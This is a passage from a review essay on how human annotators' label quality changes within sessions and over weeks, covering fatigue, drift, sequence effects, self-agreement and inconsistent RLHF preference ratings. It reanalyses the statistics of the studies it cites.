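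The odds that a labeler disagrees with the majority fall by about 39% over the first 1.6 hours, return to their starting level after 3.2 hours, and then keep rising. A labeler who disagreed on 5% of questions at the start would disagree on about 3% at 1.6 hours and about 9% after four hours. Liao and colleagues call this a bathtub curve, with a warm-up at the start and exhaustion at the end.

The rise at the end is less certain than the fitted formula makes it appear. A curve of this type that falls and then flattens must eventually turn upwards, so it could show a rise even if disagreement fell during the first hour and then stayed level. Separate estimates for each of the first four hours would avoid this problem.

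The size of the effect also depends on what counts as a break. Liao and colleagues tested this with a simpler model that left out differences between annotators and pictures. When a ten-minute break ended a session, the odds of disagreement fell by as much as 45% from their starting level before rising again, compared with only 7% when it took a 60-minute break. They call the result robust because the curve keeps its shape, but the difference in size is large. One possible reason is that a half-hour pause restores people, so the 60-minute definition groups rested workers with tired ones.

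The results were weaker in a second dataset, for which eighteen annotators spent two days judging whether objects in street scenes were pedestrians. A bathtub curve appeared at first, but it was no longer statistically significant once Liao and colleagues accounted for differences between annotators. The people who worked long stretches may have been the ones who disagreed more often anyway. Eighteen people may also have been too few to show a modest effect. In the larger dataset, the curve remained significant after the same adjustment.

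The studies at Quality Match measured disagreement rather than error, so they would miss any carelessness that most annotators shared. Disagreement depended far more on who was answering than on how long they had been working. The worst annotators had up to 54 times the odds of disagreeing.

Radiologists do more demanding work, but they also make many similar judgments in a day. Mou and colleagues cite a study by Alshabibi and colleagues (2020) in which 197 radiologists read mammograms. The share of healthy cases they correctly cleared fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning, so false alarms became more common. Bing's judges and the tweet annotators drifted the other way, towards finding fewer problems. Tiredness may push people towards whichever answer feels safest in their job. However, a comparison between times of day doesn't show how long each person had been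 reading.

Mou and colleagues also describe an analysis of 117,402 reports by trainee radiologists (Vosshenrich and colleagues, 2021). The trainees' drafts matched the final versions, which senior staff had reviewed, less closely as the working day went on, with a partial recovery around midday. The analysis measured how much the text changed, so the decline could reflect harder cases or stricter reviewers as well as tired trainees.

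### How large are the changes?

Survey researchers began studying long runs of questions well before AI researchers did. According to Beck and colleagues, most studies find that the quality of answers falls as a survey goes on. They cite a web survey study by Galesic and Bosnjak (2009) as evidence that satisficing, which means settling for a good-enough answer instead of considering all the options, becomes more likely as surveys get longer.

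Conjoint experiments are the surveys most similar to labeling, because people make the same kind of choice many times, usually between two invented profiles. Bansak and colleagues (2018) gave people up to 30 of these choices to study satisficing. *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences* (2026), which tested whether AI models could stand in for survey respondents, planned to use the same maximum but dropped the plan, partly because simulated respondents don't satisfice as people do. Thirty choices is a long survey, but a worker on CIFAR-10H would sort 30 photographs in little more than two minutes. Survey results may therefore be better evidence about the start of a labeling session than about the end.

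The table compares the main results. Only three rows report accuracy, and all three cover sessions of about 45 minutes or less. The rows on disagreement cover longer sessions.

| Study | Task | Length of run | Measure | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas and colleagues | Rating web pages from 0 to 100 | Sessions with no gap over an hour | Average score, with no answer key | Up 1.09 points per hour |
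| Beck and colleagues | Screening tweets | 50 tweets | Share of tweets labeled hateful or offensive | Down 2.8 points (hateful) and 4.5 points (offensive) from first to last |
| Mou and colleagues | Sorting photographs into ten categories | 200 photographs, about 15 minutes | Accuracy | 18 of 2,571 workers fell by more than 10 points; average fall probably under 3 points |
| Lim and colleagues | Identifying dog breeds | 250 photographs, under 45 minutes including training | Accuracy | No clear overall change among the 15 workers shown |
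| *Analysis of Human Perception in Distinguishing Real and AI-Generated Faces* | Telling real faces from AI-generated ones | One session, split into halves | Accuracy | 13 of 20 people improved and 7 got worse |
| Liao and colleagues, larger dataset | Yes-or-no questions about street scenes | Up to several hours | Disagreement with the majority | Odds down 39% after 1.6 hours, back to the starting level after 3.2 hours |
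| Liao and colleagues, smaller dataset | Identifying pedestrians | Continuous work over two days of labeling | Disagreement with the majority | No significant change after allowing for differences between annotators |

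## Do answers get worse over weeks and months?

Crowdworkers who stay on a simple job for weeks or months are, on average, about as accurate at the end as at the beginning. But members of some small teams that label the sentiment of tweets have agreed with each other less as the work went on. In one project, agreement between pairs of annotators fell from 94% to 68% in about ten weeks. These findings conflict less than they seem to, partly because the early agreement in that project was suspiciously high.

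### Nine months on Mechanical Turk

The best evidence for stability comes from Visual Genome, a large collection of photographs with written descriptions, questions and answers. Hata and colleagues analysed 8.89 million annotations that about 6,400 Mechanical Turk workers made for it over nine months. In each task, workers wrote five to ten short descriptions of parts of a photograph, wrote seven questions with answers about each of two photographs, or voted on whether each of 50 question-answer pairs was correct. A task took three or four minutes and paid about $6 an hour.

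The analysis concentrates on people who did at least 100 tasks of one kind, which takes five to seven hours. Hata and colleagues counted a description or question-answer pair as correct if most of the workers who checked it approved it. They counted a verification vote as correct if it matched the majority. Average accuracy barely moved:

| Task | Workers with at least 100 tasks | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy at the end |
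|---|---|---|---|
| Image descriptions | 657 | 97.9% | 96.6% |
| Questions and answers | 128 | 88.4% | 87.5% |
| Verification | 177 | 88.1% | 89.0% |

The changes are small in percentage points, but the error rate for descriptions rose by more than half, from 2.1% to 3.4%. If the published spreads are standard deviations, the 95% margin of error is about 1.2 points for this 1.3-point fall in accuracy and about 0.8 points for the 0.9-point rise in verification, so both changes may well be real. The fall for questions and answers could easily be chance.

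On all three tasks, individual workers' accuracy rose or fell by about three points on average, but the average across workers changed less because the gains and losses largely cancelled out.

The time per verification vote also fell by about 25%, from 4.5 seconds to under 3.4. It fell quickly at first and then leveled off, as it usually does when people learn a skill. The workers did not become less accurate, so their speed was not a sign of carelessness.

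Workers' writing did become slightly more repetitive. Hata and colleagues measured the share of neighbouring word pairs that were distinct across each worker's consecutive tasks. That share fell from 82.4% to 78.4% for descriptions and from 60.7% to 54.0% for questions. Each description task lost about two distinct pairs, and each question task about three.

A few workers went much further and wrote nearly the same general sentences for almost every photograph. Hata and colleagues found that these workers made up about 7% of the people writing descriptions and 2% of those writing questions. Their cutoff was somewhat arbitrary. They classed a worker as repetitive if the variety in that worker's writing was at least as far below the average as the most varied worker's was above it.

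Repetition like this doesn't lower accuracy, because the voters judged only whether a sentence was true. If someone wrote "the picture has colors in it" under every photograph, the voters would judge it true each time, but the buyer would get less for the money.

### Did workers aim for the minimum?

Steady accuracy might mean that workers had found the lowest quality an employer would accept and stayed there. Hata and colleagues tested this in an experiment with 1,134 new workers. Each task had 58 picture captions to verify, three of which were attention checks. A worker's rating was the share of the last 30 checks they had answered correctly. If the rating was below a threshold, the researchers rejected the task, unless the worker had passed all three checks in that task.

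Hata and colleagues randomly set the threshold at 96% or 70%. They also randomly chose whether workers saw their rating and the threshold or learned only whether each task was accepted.

Average ratings were between 93.3% and 95.2% in all four groups, and the differences were not statistically significant. One group could see that 70% was enough. Its workers could have missed eight of every 30 checks without penalty, but they averaged 93.6%. Almost all of them kept working even if their rating fell below 70%, so careless workers leaving can't explain much of that high average.

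The threshold did affect how long people stayed. Of the 267 workers who could see that they needed 96%, 200 stopped once their rating fell below it. Hata and colleagues conclude that people leave a job they can't do well enough rather than try to improve. But the requirement was harsh, since it allowed only one miss in 30. A worker who is right 94% of the time has a 54% chance of missing at least two of 30, so probably many of those who quit were ordinary careful workers and some who stayed were lucky.

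The experiment is good evidence that workers don't cut their effort to the minimum, but weak evidence about what happens over months of work. The average worker did ten tasks, which took about 40 minutes, and fewer than one in ten reached the fiftieth task. The attention checks were deliberately obvious. One paired the caption "A very tall sailboat" with a photograph of a woman in a white dress. A worker could become much less careful with ambiguous captions and still pass such checks. Rejections also damage a worker's approval record, so even workers with a 70% threshold had a reason to stay well above it.

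Hata and colleagues also found that workers' early accuracy predicts their later accuracy. Among people who wrote questions for at least 200 tasks, accuracy on the first five tasks, which contain 70 question-answer pairs, predicted accuracy on the last tenth with an average error of 3.4 points. Guessing that everyone would perform at the overall average gave an error of 6.9 points.

The result is useful for choosing workers, but it can't show that nobody declined, because the prediction error of 3.4 points is larger than any average change in the table. A curve fitted to the first 200 tasks cut the error to 1.4 points. However, for workers who did 200 to 220 tasks in total, the first 200 overlap with the last tenth of their tasks, which makes the prediction easier.

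### Who stayed, and for how long

Measuring time as a percentage of each worker's total hides any dips within sessions and also combines people with very different amounts of experience. Someone who wrote descriptions for 100 tasks reached 100% after about seven hours, while the busiest 1% averaged 5,455 tasks each, or about 360 hours. The median in the long-term group was 349 tasks, about 23 hours of work. If people start to decline only after 100 hours, most of this group didn't work long enough to show it.

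Most workers left well before that. Only 657 of the 2,674 people who wrote descriptions reached 100 tasks, and less than 5% of those who did verification did (177 of 3,913). About a tenth of all workers were still active in the final week. People who found the work tiring or dull had probably left, and their absence may have kept the averages up.

This matters less to someone buying labels than to someone who wants to know whether a person picked in advance could do thousands of tasks without getting worse. The people who stayed wrote 94.5% of the descriptions and cast about two thirds of the verification votes, so most of the data came from workers whose accuracy stayed steady.

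Relying on other workers' votes is less of a problem. The researchers judged 1,000 items themselves and matched the majority 98.2% of the time, and new voters who rechecked items six months later almost always agreed with the original voters. So a shared change in what workers accepted as true probably didn't hide a large decline.

### Three students and 3,565 tweets

Abdulmumin and colleagues found the steepest reported fall in quality, among three student annotators. The students were native speakers of Setswana, a southern African language, and their university paid them by the hour. Each student labeled every tweet as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate. After training on 65 tweets, they labeled seven batches of 500 tweets each between mid-March and late May.

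Their agreement, measured by free-marginal kappa, fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last. With five labels, chance agreement is 20%, so the raw figure is easy to recover:

raw agreement = 0.8 × kappa + 0.2

The students agreed on about 94% of labels in the first batch and 68% in the last. More than half of the drop came between the fourth and fifth batches, when agreement fell from 86% to 71%.

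Abdulmumin and colleagues looked for signs of inattentive labeling. The average run of identical labels grew from 1.4 or 1.5 tweets in training to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last two batches, mostly because of two students. They take this as evidence that those two had stopped thinking about each tweet.

But careful annotators also produce runs of the same label. If the tweets came in random order and everyone read every word, runs would average about 1.6 tweets with the mix of labels in the finished dataset. In a batch with 60% of one label, 30% of another and 10% of a third, the average would be 1.85. The longer runs could therefore mean that the later tweets were more alike, or that two students had come to favour one label. Favouring one label would be a form of drift, but a student could do that while still reading every tweet.

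The students' median time between labels also fell, from about 20 seconds in training to under nine by the sixth batch. Most of the speedup came by the second batch, when agreement was still high. Their speed had leveled off before agreement fell sharply in the fifth batch, so rushing is not a good explanation for the drop.

Tweet length does not explain the disagreement either, since agreement was only slightly lower on the longest tweets than on the shortest. The students mostly disagreed about whether a tweet was negative or neutral. Under their guidelines, a factual statement about a bad event was neutral, and only language that openly passed judgment was negative. That distinction is hard to apply to political tweets, which are often ironic or indirect.

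### Nine hundred tweets in the same minute

Abdulmumin and colleagues found that the best predictor of agreement was how close together in time the three students had labeled a tweet.

| Time between the first and last label | Tweets | Kappa | Raw agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under a minute | 901 | 0.98 | 98% |
| 1 to 60 minutes | 120 | 0.80 | 84% |
| 1 hour to 1 day | 386 | 0.80 | 84% |
| Over a day | 2,148 | 0.65 | 72% |

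They suggest that people who label at the same time share a context and have similar energy levels. They recommend that annotators finish each batch within a short window, such as 48 hours, or label together in online sessions.

The top row is strange, though, because the students are supposed to have worked independently and on their own schedules. For 901 tweets, all three students entered their labels within a minute of one another, while the gap was between a minute and an hour for only 120 tweets. Even if they had started at the same time, gaps of several minutes should have been common. A batch of 500 tweets takes one person one to three hours, so if one person is 10% faster than another, they will be a minute apart after about ten minutes.

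The most likely explanation is that they went through many of the early tweets together, in person or on a call. They may have discussed the answers. If so, the 98% is partly a result of those discussions, and the apparent decline is partly a result of the discussions ending. The timestamps can't prove this, and a quirk in how the software saved labels could produce a similar pattern.

The rest of the table supports the same conclusion. Agreement drops from 98% to 84% once the gap exceeds a minute, then stays there for gaps of up to a day. A student's standards seem unlikely to shift within the hour and then hold steady until evening, although 120 tweets is a small sample.

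Timing is also hard to separate from experience. The average gap between a tweet's first and last label was under a day in the first two batches and over 20 days in the seventh. Only 1,407 tweets, less than three batches' worth, received all three labels within a day. The long gaps therefore came mostly in the later batches, which also overlapped with the students' tests and deadlines.

A researcher could test this better by using the released timestamps to select only the tweets with gaps of more than a day, then comparing agreement on the early ones with agreement on the late ones. If early agreement was already around 72%, most of the fall came from a change in how the students worked together. If it was much higher, their judgments diverged over the ten weeks.

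### Thirty batches of Nigerian tweets

*NaijaSenti*, the collection of Nigerian tweets, is a useful comparison because it used the same five labels and annotation software. For each language, three native speakers each labeled roughly 30,000 tweets. After every batch of 1,000, they discussed the tweets to which all three had given different labels, and the organisers updated the guidelines. Even so, agreement fell in all three languages for which the organisers plotted it. The fall was smallest for Igbo, and only the Yorùbá team's kappa stayed at 0.5 or above throughout.

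The organisers didn't investigate the cause. They had three other people relabel 200 random tweets in each language, and the new majority matched the existing labels about 75% to 85% of the time. A larger sample, split into early and late batches, could have shown whether the later labels were less accurate or just less unanimous.

The Setswana students' final agreement of 68% looks normal for three people sorting tweets separately, and the 94% they started with looks unusually high. *NaijaSenti* used a version of kappa that estimates chance agreement from how often each label occurs. Converting its kappa values to raw agreement, using the label shares in the final dataset, gives roughly 65% for Hausa, 68% for Igbo and 70% for Yorùbá.

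### Projects where quality held up or improved

In other long projects on difficult material, answers have not gotten worse. In *Annotating the Annotators*, Bassi, Dimitrov and colleagues (2025) followed professional annotators who searched memes for 22 persuasion techniques, such as name-calling and appeals to fear. Every week for about three months, an expert rechecked 100 memes and went over the mistakes with the team. The error rate was lower after the first week, apart from temporary jumps around the seventh and eleventh sessions.

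The study had no comparison group without feedback, and people often improve after their first week anyway. However, wrong labels tended to drop soon after the expert explained them, while techniques that the annotators had missed altogether remained common throughout. In total, there were 1,102 omissions and 706 wrong labels. Lapses of attention would be likely to cause omissions, and explaining a definition again does little to prevent them.

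Bassi and colleagues also found that, from week to week, agreement among the annotators was not significantly correlated with how well their work matched the expert's. With only about 13 sessions, a correlation would have to exceed roughly 0.55 to be significant, so the study could have missed a moderate one. Even so, the result is a reason not to treat the falling agreement on Setswana and Nigerian tweets as falling accuracy.

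Overall agreement barely changed in the four-week study of social influence by Markiewicz and colleagues, but the experts and non-experts differed. Agreement rose from 0.383 to 0.405 among the experts (psychologists and communication specialists) and went from 0.290 to 0.286 among the non-experts (teenagers, parents and teachers). The experts also wrote more the second time, listing an average of 3.27 possible consequences per dialogue, up from 2.28. Tired people would be expected to write less. But the workload was light, at about 20 hours in a month for about 205 dialogues at six minutes each.

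When answers do change over weeks, they often change suddenly. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) had two annotators judge antitheses in research papers. One annotator labeled 5.6% of items from 2026 papers "annoying" in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, done on a different day. The rate was flat within each batch, and items came in random order, so neither tiredness during a batch nor a run of worse sentences explains the jump. The analysis of the first batch, which came before the second, might have influenced the annotator.

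Quality also changed abruptly in the Setswana students' fifth batch and in the bad weeks of the meme project. If the labelers had been wearing down gradually, quality would have declined slowly. The sudden changes suggest that something happened between batches, such as exams, a new reading of the guidelines or a different way of working.

### Why the results conflict

Part of the conflict comes from the choice of measure. Hata and colleagues compared each worker's verification votes with the majority of three votes, which included the worker's own. If the Setswana students were scored the same way, almost every disagreement would count only one of the three students as wrong, because few tweets received three different labels. Their score would fall from about 97% to 84%, so the 32-point drop in kappa corresponds to a 13-point drop on a scale like the one Hata and colleagues used. That is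 still far more than the one-point changes on Mechanical Turk.

The freedom to quit probably explains more. Most crowdworkers left Visual Genome early, while all three students stayed to the end, even though their last batch took a month and overlapped with exam preparation.

With only three students on the team, a change in one of them could also have produced the whole fall in agreement. If two students kept agreeing with each other 94% of the time and the third came to agree with each of them only 55% of the time, average agreement would be 68%. A factored cognition project that relies on a handful of regulars would also be vulnerable to a change in one person.

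Payment is a weaker explanation. Crowdworkers were paid by the task, which rewards rushing, yet it was the students, paid by the hour, whose results got worse. The risk of rejection may matter more than whether pay is by the task or the hour, because a careless crowdworker could lose both the fee and future jobs. But the threshold experiment compared only strict and lenient rules, so it can't show what crowdworkers would do if nobody ever rejected their work.

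The tasks also differed in how much interpretation they needed. A labeler who is half paying attention can still confirm that zebras have stripes, but may well miss the irony in a political tweet. Clear rules probably help over long periods too. The scholar who annotated medieval Latin was almost perfectly consistent across months, although *Correction as Annotation* points out that stability is easiest on repeated phrases. Ambiguity can't fully explain the differences, because the meme and social influence projects were at least as hard to judge and their quality did not decline. It may mainly determine whether a loss of care shows up in the answers.

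## How consistent is one worker from item to item and from week to week?

When crowdworkers see a difficult item again two weeks later, they give a different answer about a quarter of the time. Their answers also depend a little on the items they have just seen. Both kinds of inconsistency can be present from the first page of a job, before workers have had time to get tired, so unreliable answers at the end of a long run show decline only if the early answers were more reliable.

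### The influence of the previous item

A sequence effect occurs when earlier items or answers influence the answer to the current one. For example, a teacher might mark an average essay right after an excellent one. If the teacher starts from the last mark and adjusts too little, the average essay gets too high a mark, which psychologists call assimilation. If the excellent essay raises the teacher's standards, the average one gets too low a mark, which is called contrast.

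These effects are easiest to find when items come in random order, because neighbouring items are then unrelated and their labels should be too. If half of all reviews are positive and half negative, an annotator's label should match the previous one about 50% of the time. A rate of 55% suggests assimilation, and 45% suggests contrast. Statisticians call this link between neighbouring values autocorrelation. A high match rate is easy to misread as assimilation, because it also occurs when an annotator marks nearly everything positive or when their standards drift slowly during the session.

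Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, looked for sequence effects in existing crowdsourced data with this model:

answer = β₀ + β₁ × previous answer + β₂ × correct answer + noise

If workers considered only the item in front of them, β₁ would be zero. A positive value means assimilation and a negative one means contrast.

In two of the tasks, workers gave yes-or-no answers about whether one sentence followed from another, or whether one event happened before another. Among workers who were right at least 60% of the time, β₁ was −0.17 on a log-odds scale for the first task and −0.57 for the second. This means that a worker who says yes half the time after a no would say yes after a yes about 46% of the time in the first task and 36% in the second. As in the study of hateful tweets, everyone saw a batch in the same order, so the published significance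 levels probably overstate the strength of the evidence.

Contrast is one possible reason for the negative values. Another is the gambler's fallacy, in which someone who expects about as many yeses as noes feels that a no is due after a run of yeses. Mathur and colleagues cite a 2016 study that found the same habit in loan officers, asylum judges and baseball umpires.

Scores for machine translations showed assimilation instead. Workers used a 100-point slider to rate how well each translation kept the meaning of the original, in batches of 100. Among good workers β₁ was 0.03, so a previous score 20 points higher would raise the next one by 0.6 points. Among workers whose ratings had failed the quality checks β₁ was 0.19, so the same difference would raise the next score by almost four points.

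The figure for good workers probably understates the effect. Mathur and colleagues treated the average score from many workers as the correct answer, but those workers had all seen the translations in the same order. The average therefore already included any influence of the previous item that the workers shared.

A simpler comparison, which avoids this problem, showed that translations scored 0.18 standard deviations higher after a good translation than after a poor one. Averaging the scores of 15 workers reduced the difference only to 0.12, because all 15 had seen the same translation just before each one they scored. Some of the difference could be due to chance, since the twelve batches had only 1,200 positions in total and good translations may have happened to follow one another.

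The effect also weakened as people worked. Among good workers, β₁ fell from 0.044 in the first third of a batch to 0.032 in the second and 0.015 in the last. Mathur and colleagues suggest that people were still learning how to use the scale early in the batch. The decline is the opposite of what we would see if fatigue had made workers lean more on their previous answer. In this respect, the late answers were better than the early ones.

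### Do poor pages make the next page look better?

People who judge search results show both kinds of effect. Scholer and colleagues (2013) controlled the quality of the first twenty documents that each judge saw. According to Thomas and colleagues, judges who started with good documents scored the next 28 about 0.3 points lower on a four-point scale than judges who started with poor ones, a difference of a tenth of the scale's range. A tenth of Bing's 100-point scale would be ten points, far more than the drift of about one point per hour that Thomas and colleagues found within sessions. *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased* (2024), which looks for the same effect in language models, describes the early documents as setting a threshold for the later ones.

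Shokouhi, White and Yilmaz (2015), in *Anchoring and Adjustment in Relevance Estimation*, found mostly the opposite. They chose 400 search queries and hired 220 Bing judges in three groups. One group rated a target page on its own. The other two first rated a different page for the same query. Judges who had just rated a page "good" or "perfect" were more likely to give the target that same label than judges who saw the target alone. But judges who had just rated a page "bad" were less likely to rate the target "bad".

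Only the result for "good" pages is strong. The published p-values for the other two labels are 0.0028 and 0.0093, but these match a test for two possible labels, and the judges had three. The corrected values are about 0.012 and 0.034. Habit may also explain part of the result, because Shokouhi and colleagues grouped the targets by the label the judges themselves had given the first page. A judge who often chooses "good" will tend to choose it twice in a row.

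Carterette and Soboroff studied judgments from TREC, a long-running series of search benchmarks. After a judge called one document relevant, the next was 22% more likely than usual to be called relevant too (for example, about 37% instead of 30%). Shokouhi and colleagues point out that this analysis had no labels from people who hadn't seen an earlier document, so the pattern may have arisen because similar documents were next to each other.

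Thomas and colleagues studied a longer stretch of work, with more than 300,000 labels from almost 600 Bing judges. They compared the first label in each session with the later ones. When the first label was "bad", later labels were 9% more likely than usual to be "bad" and 14% less likely to be "perfect". When it was "perfect", later labels were 47% more likely to be "perfect". Of the five labels, all except "fair", which judges seldom used, were more common later in sessions that began with them.

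Those percentages reflect both anchoring, the pull of an early answer on later ones, and ordinary differences between judges. Someone who gives high scores all year will probably start a session with a high score and give more of them later, even without anchoring. The decline in matches over a session is much better evidence of anchoring than the percentages are. The second label matched the first most often, the third somewhat less often, and so on until the rate leveled off shortly after the tenth. A permanent habit would not produce this decline, because it would affect the second label and the fiftieth equally.

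Shokouhi and colleagues think their results differ from those of Scholer and colleagues because the lead-ins differed in length. Twenty poor documents can lower a judge's expectations of the whole collection, so that an average document looks impressive. One document is too few to do that, but it can lead the judge to expect the next one to be similar.

Thomas and colleagues add an idea from the psychologists Epley and Gilovich, that people who start from their own earlier answer adjust it for the differences they notice. The score for a second page therefore stays close to the first page's score if the pages look alike, but can move far from it if they are obviously different.

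Both explanations are plausible, but they were proposed after the results were known, and together they could fit almost any pattern. An experiment could test both by varying the number of early documents and how much they differ in quality from the later ones.

The answer format may also matter, since the yes-or-no tasks showed contrast and the translation slider showed assimilation. But in *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset*, an annotator who used a slider from 0 (fully objective) to 100 (fully subjective) described contrast in an interview. After several subjective texts in a row, the annotator felt they had started to look for signs of objectivity and had scored the next texts as more objective than they otherwise would have. As in the experiment with twenty documents, a whole series of texts came first.

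Sequence effects are easy to mistake for drift. If everyone in a batch starts with several poor pages, the inflated scores that follow will look as if the workers are becoming more generous. Mathur and colleagues recommend showing each worker the items in a separate random order. Individual answers are still affected, but the errors differ from worker to worker and tend to cancel out in the average.

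### Asking the same person twice

Few researchers check whether annotators agree with themselves. Abercrombie and colleagues searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers on computational linguistics and found only 56 that reported self-agreement. Fifteen of the 56 didn't give enough detail to work out how long the researchers waited before repeating an item. Most of the others repeated items within the same session.

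With longer gaps between rounds, workers in two studies repeated their own answers only about three quarters of the time. In *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability*, Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023) asked crowdworkers to label hate speech twice, and people gave the same answer 74.5% of the time on average. The later study by Abercrombie and colleagues covered four tasks, with 50 items in each and two weeks between rounds. The sixteen people who completed everything repeated their answers 74.2% of the time overall, from 69.2% when judging sentiment to 80.5% when deciding whether a phrase referred to anything.

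People were not reliably more consistent on the supposedly objective tasks than on the subjective ones. They were slightly less consistent when judging whether one sentence followed from another (72.6%) than when judging whether a message was offensive (74.4%).

Self-agreement sets a limit on accuracy. If an item has one correct answer and a person gives two different answers, at least one of them is wrong. Someone who changes 26% of their answers therefore can't be more than 87% accurate across the two rounds. If managers tested such a worker only in the last week of a job, they might conclude that the long run of questions had caused errors the worker had been making since the first day.

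All 16 workers were inconsistent, not just a few careless ones. Each had a perfect approval record on the recruitment site, and their self-agreement ranged from 67.5% to 81.5%, with a standard deviation of 4.3 points. With 200 items each, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about three points, so the real differences between workers were small.

Professional judges also change their minds. Thomas and colleagues describe a study in which TREC judges were shown near-identical copies of documents they had already judged for the same topic. They gave the copy a different label 15% to 24% of the time, depending on the collection. In only some collections, the rate rose with the time between the two judgments.

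The table compares these results with others from earlier sections.

| Study | What people judged | Time between judgments | Consistency with themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Correction as Annotation* | Grammar of repeated phrases in medieval Latin | Weeks or months | At least 99.3% the same |
| TREC judges, as reported by Thomas and colleagues | Relevance of near-identical documents | Varied | 76–85% the same |
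| Abercrombie and colleagues | Four language tasks, disputed items only | Two weeks | 74.2% the same |
| *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* | Similarity of two texts, from 1 to 5 | At least 12 other items | 74% the same, all within one point |
| *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* | Subjectivity from 0 to 100, mostly disputed texts | Four months | Correlations of 0.579 and 0.419 |
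| Shvets | Functions of passages in three myths | Five weeks to ten months | Kappa of 0.17–0.29 |

### Why the results differ so much

One reason is how researchers chose the items. Suppose a worker always gives the same answer on clear items but picks one of two labels at random on borderline ones. The worker will change, on average, half of the borderline answers when labeling them again. If 10% of the items are borderline, self-agreement will be 95%. If half are borderline, it will be 75%.

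Abercrombie and colleagues chose items on which earlier annotators had disagreed, so people probably change far fewer than a quarter of their answers in an ordinary job. The Estonian project also chose mostly disputed texts for its annotators to rescore. It picked 220 of the 250 because one person's original score was more than 50 points from the average of the other two. On the other 30 texts, most scores changed by up to 25 points, which is still a quarter of the scale.

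How consistent a worker looks also depends on the measure. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity*, eight people rated pairs of texts for overall similarity, then for similarity of meaning and of form. Each person saw three of the pairs twice in each round, which gave 24 repeats for each kind of rating. The repeat rating was always within one point of the first, while two different people's ratings were within one point of each other 78% to 84% of the time.

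Only 53 of the 72 repeated ratings (74%) were exactly the same, which is almost identical to the figure from Abercrombie and colleagues. Exact matches are harder to achieve with five possible ratings than with two or three labels, so these raters were still somewhat more consistent. But their test was also easier, because a repeat could come after as few as 12 other pairs and they may have remembered their first rating. With only 24 repeats, the true rate of larger changes could be as high as 12%, even if none of them changed by more than a point.

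Memory was a smaller problem over four months. The two Estonian annotators recognised some of the texts but said they couldn't remember how they had scored them.

Tasks also differ in how fully the instructions determine the answer. The Latin annotator had clear rules, while the expert who labeled the Sumerian myths had only seven label names, such as "disruption" and "negotiation", with no definitions. The expert had invented the scheme, so unfamiliarity with it can't explain the changes.

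In *Inanna's Descent*, one of the three myths, the expert's readings went through much the same functions but often switched from one to the next at a slightly different point. A function started one segment earlier or later than in another reading 30 times, against 12 expected by chance. It started at exactly the same place only eight times, about what chance would produce. The expert seems to have kept a similar view of the story while moving the borders between its stages. A kappa score counts such a shift as full disagreement. However, Shvets noticed the pattern before designing the test for it, and the readings all came from one person.

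None of these studies compared repeated judgments from early in a long run with those from late in one, so they show how inconsistent people are in general, but not whether they become less consistent after a thousand items.

### Some answers may not express a preference

Inconsistent answers are a particular concern in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training language models. People rate or compare a model's responses, a second model learns to predict their judgments, and the first model learns to give responses that the second predicts people will like. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many of these ratings don't reflect genuine preferences.

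Survey research and psychology offer two possible explanations for why a person's answers change. In 1964, Converse reported that people who answered the same political questions at different times gave nearly unrelated answers on several issues. Many apparently had no opinion and answered anyway, perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes. In other cases, people construct a preference on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind, so a different wording or context produces a different answer.

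Ghafouri and colleagues looked for both in PRISM and PluriHarms, two sets of human ratings on 100-point scales. In PRISM they found 683 pairs of nearly identical chatbot exchanges in which the same person had rated both exchanges. The two ratings differed by at least 15 points in 136 pairs (20%). They also report that the median annotator was inconsistent on 56% of such pairs. Both figures can be right only if people with many pairs were much more consistent than people with few, so the median annotator's rate is probably based on only a few pairs.

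In 44 of these inconsistencies, the prompt and response were identical both times. Ghafouri and colleagues classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as errors in doing the task and one as a genuine but unsettled view. One person rated a chatbot's routine reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The researchers suggest that this answer could seem balanced or evasive, depending on what the person had in mind.

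These classifications rest largely on the content of the exchange, on the assumption that nobody has a real preference about a plain greeting. That assumption is reasonable, but the content can't show what the annotator was thinking. Someone who had just read an unusually good or bad response might judge the greeting differently, and the variation in scores would then be a sequence effect.

In PluriHarms, people rated how harmful various requests to a chatbot were. In three pairs, the two requests meant the same thing in different words. On these pairs, 17% of the ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

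Ghafouri and colleagues then tested whether inconsistent annotators affect the overall result. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of requests. The more consistent half of the annotators rated requests 13 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half. If inconsistency were just random noise around a shared opinion, the two halves should have had similar averages.

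But the way they measured inconsistency could produce much of that difference. An annotator who rates every request between 91 and 100 can never give two of them scores 15 points apart, and so always counts as consistent. Someone who uses the whole scale has many more chances to look inconsistent, and will usually have a lower average. Removing "inconsistent" people may therefore make the panel harsher but not more thoughtful. Comparing annotators with similar average ratings would be a fairer test. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether this kind of filtering would produce better models.

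They report that the inconsistencies remain among annotators who pass attention checks and answer clear items consistently. These annotators probably weren't careless throughout, though they may have rushed the difficult ratings. Personal characteristics such as age or politics explained almost none of the variation, so a project couldn't easily use them to screen out inconsistent people in advance.

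### Variation as information

Many researchers would be reluctant to remove inconsistent answers. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, argues that differences between labels often carry information about the item. The question of whether a photograph contains a bird usually has one answer, but people may reasonably give different answers about whether a comment is toxic. Plank prefers the word "variation" because "disagreement" implies that only one view can be right. A majority vote discards the minority's view, and removing disputed items wastes data and can make a model worse.

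Plank still counts some differences as errors, such as slips of attention, and describes separating errors from genuine variation as an important unsolved problem. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that some inconsistency is informative. If a person prefers one response to another in 75% of contexts, that can be a real but weak preference, and a model can reasonably learn from it. The dispute is mainly about how many answers reflect no preference.

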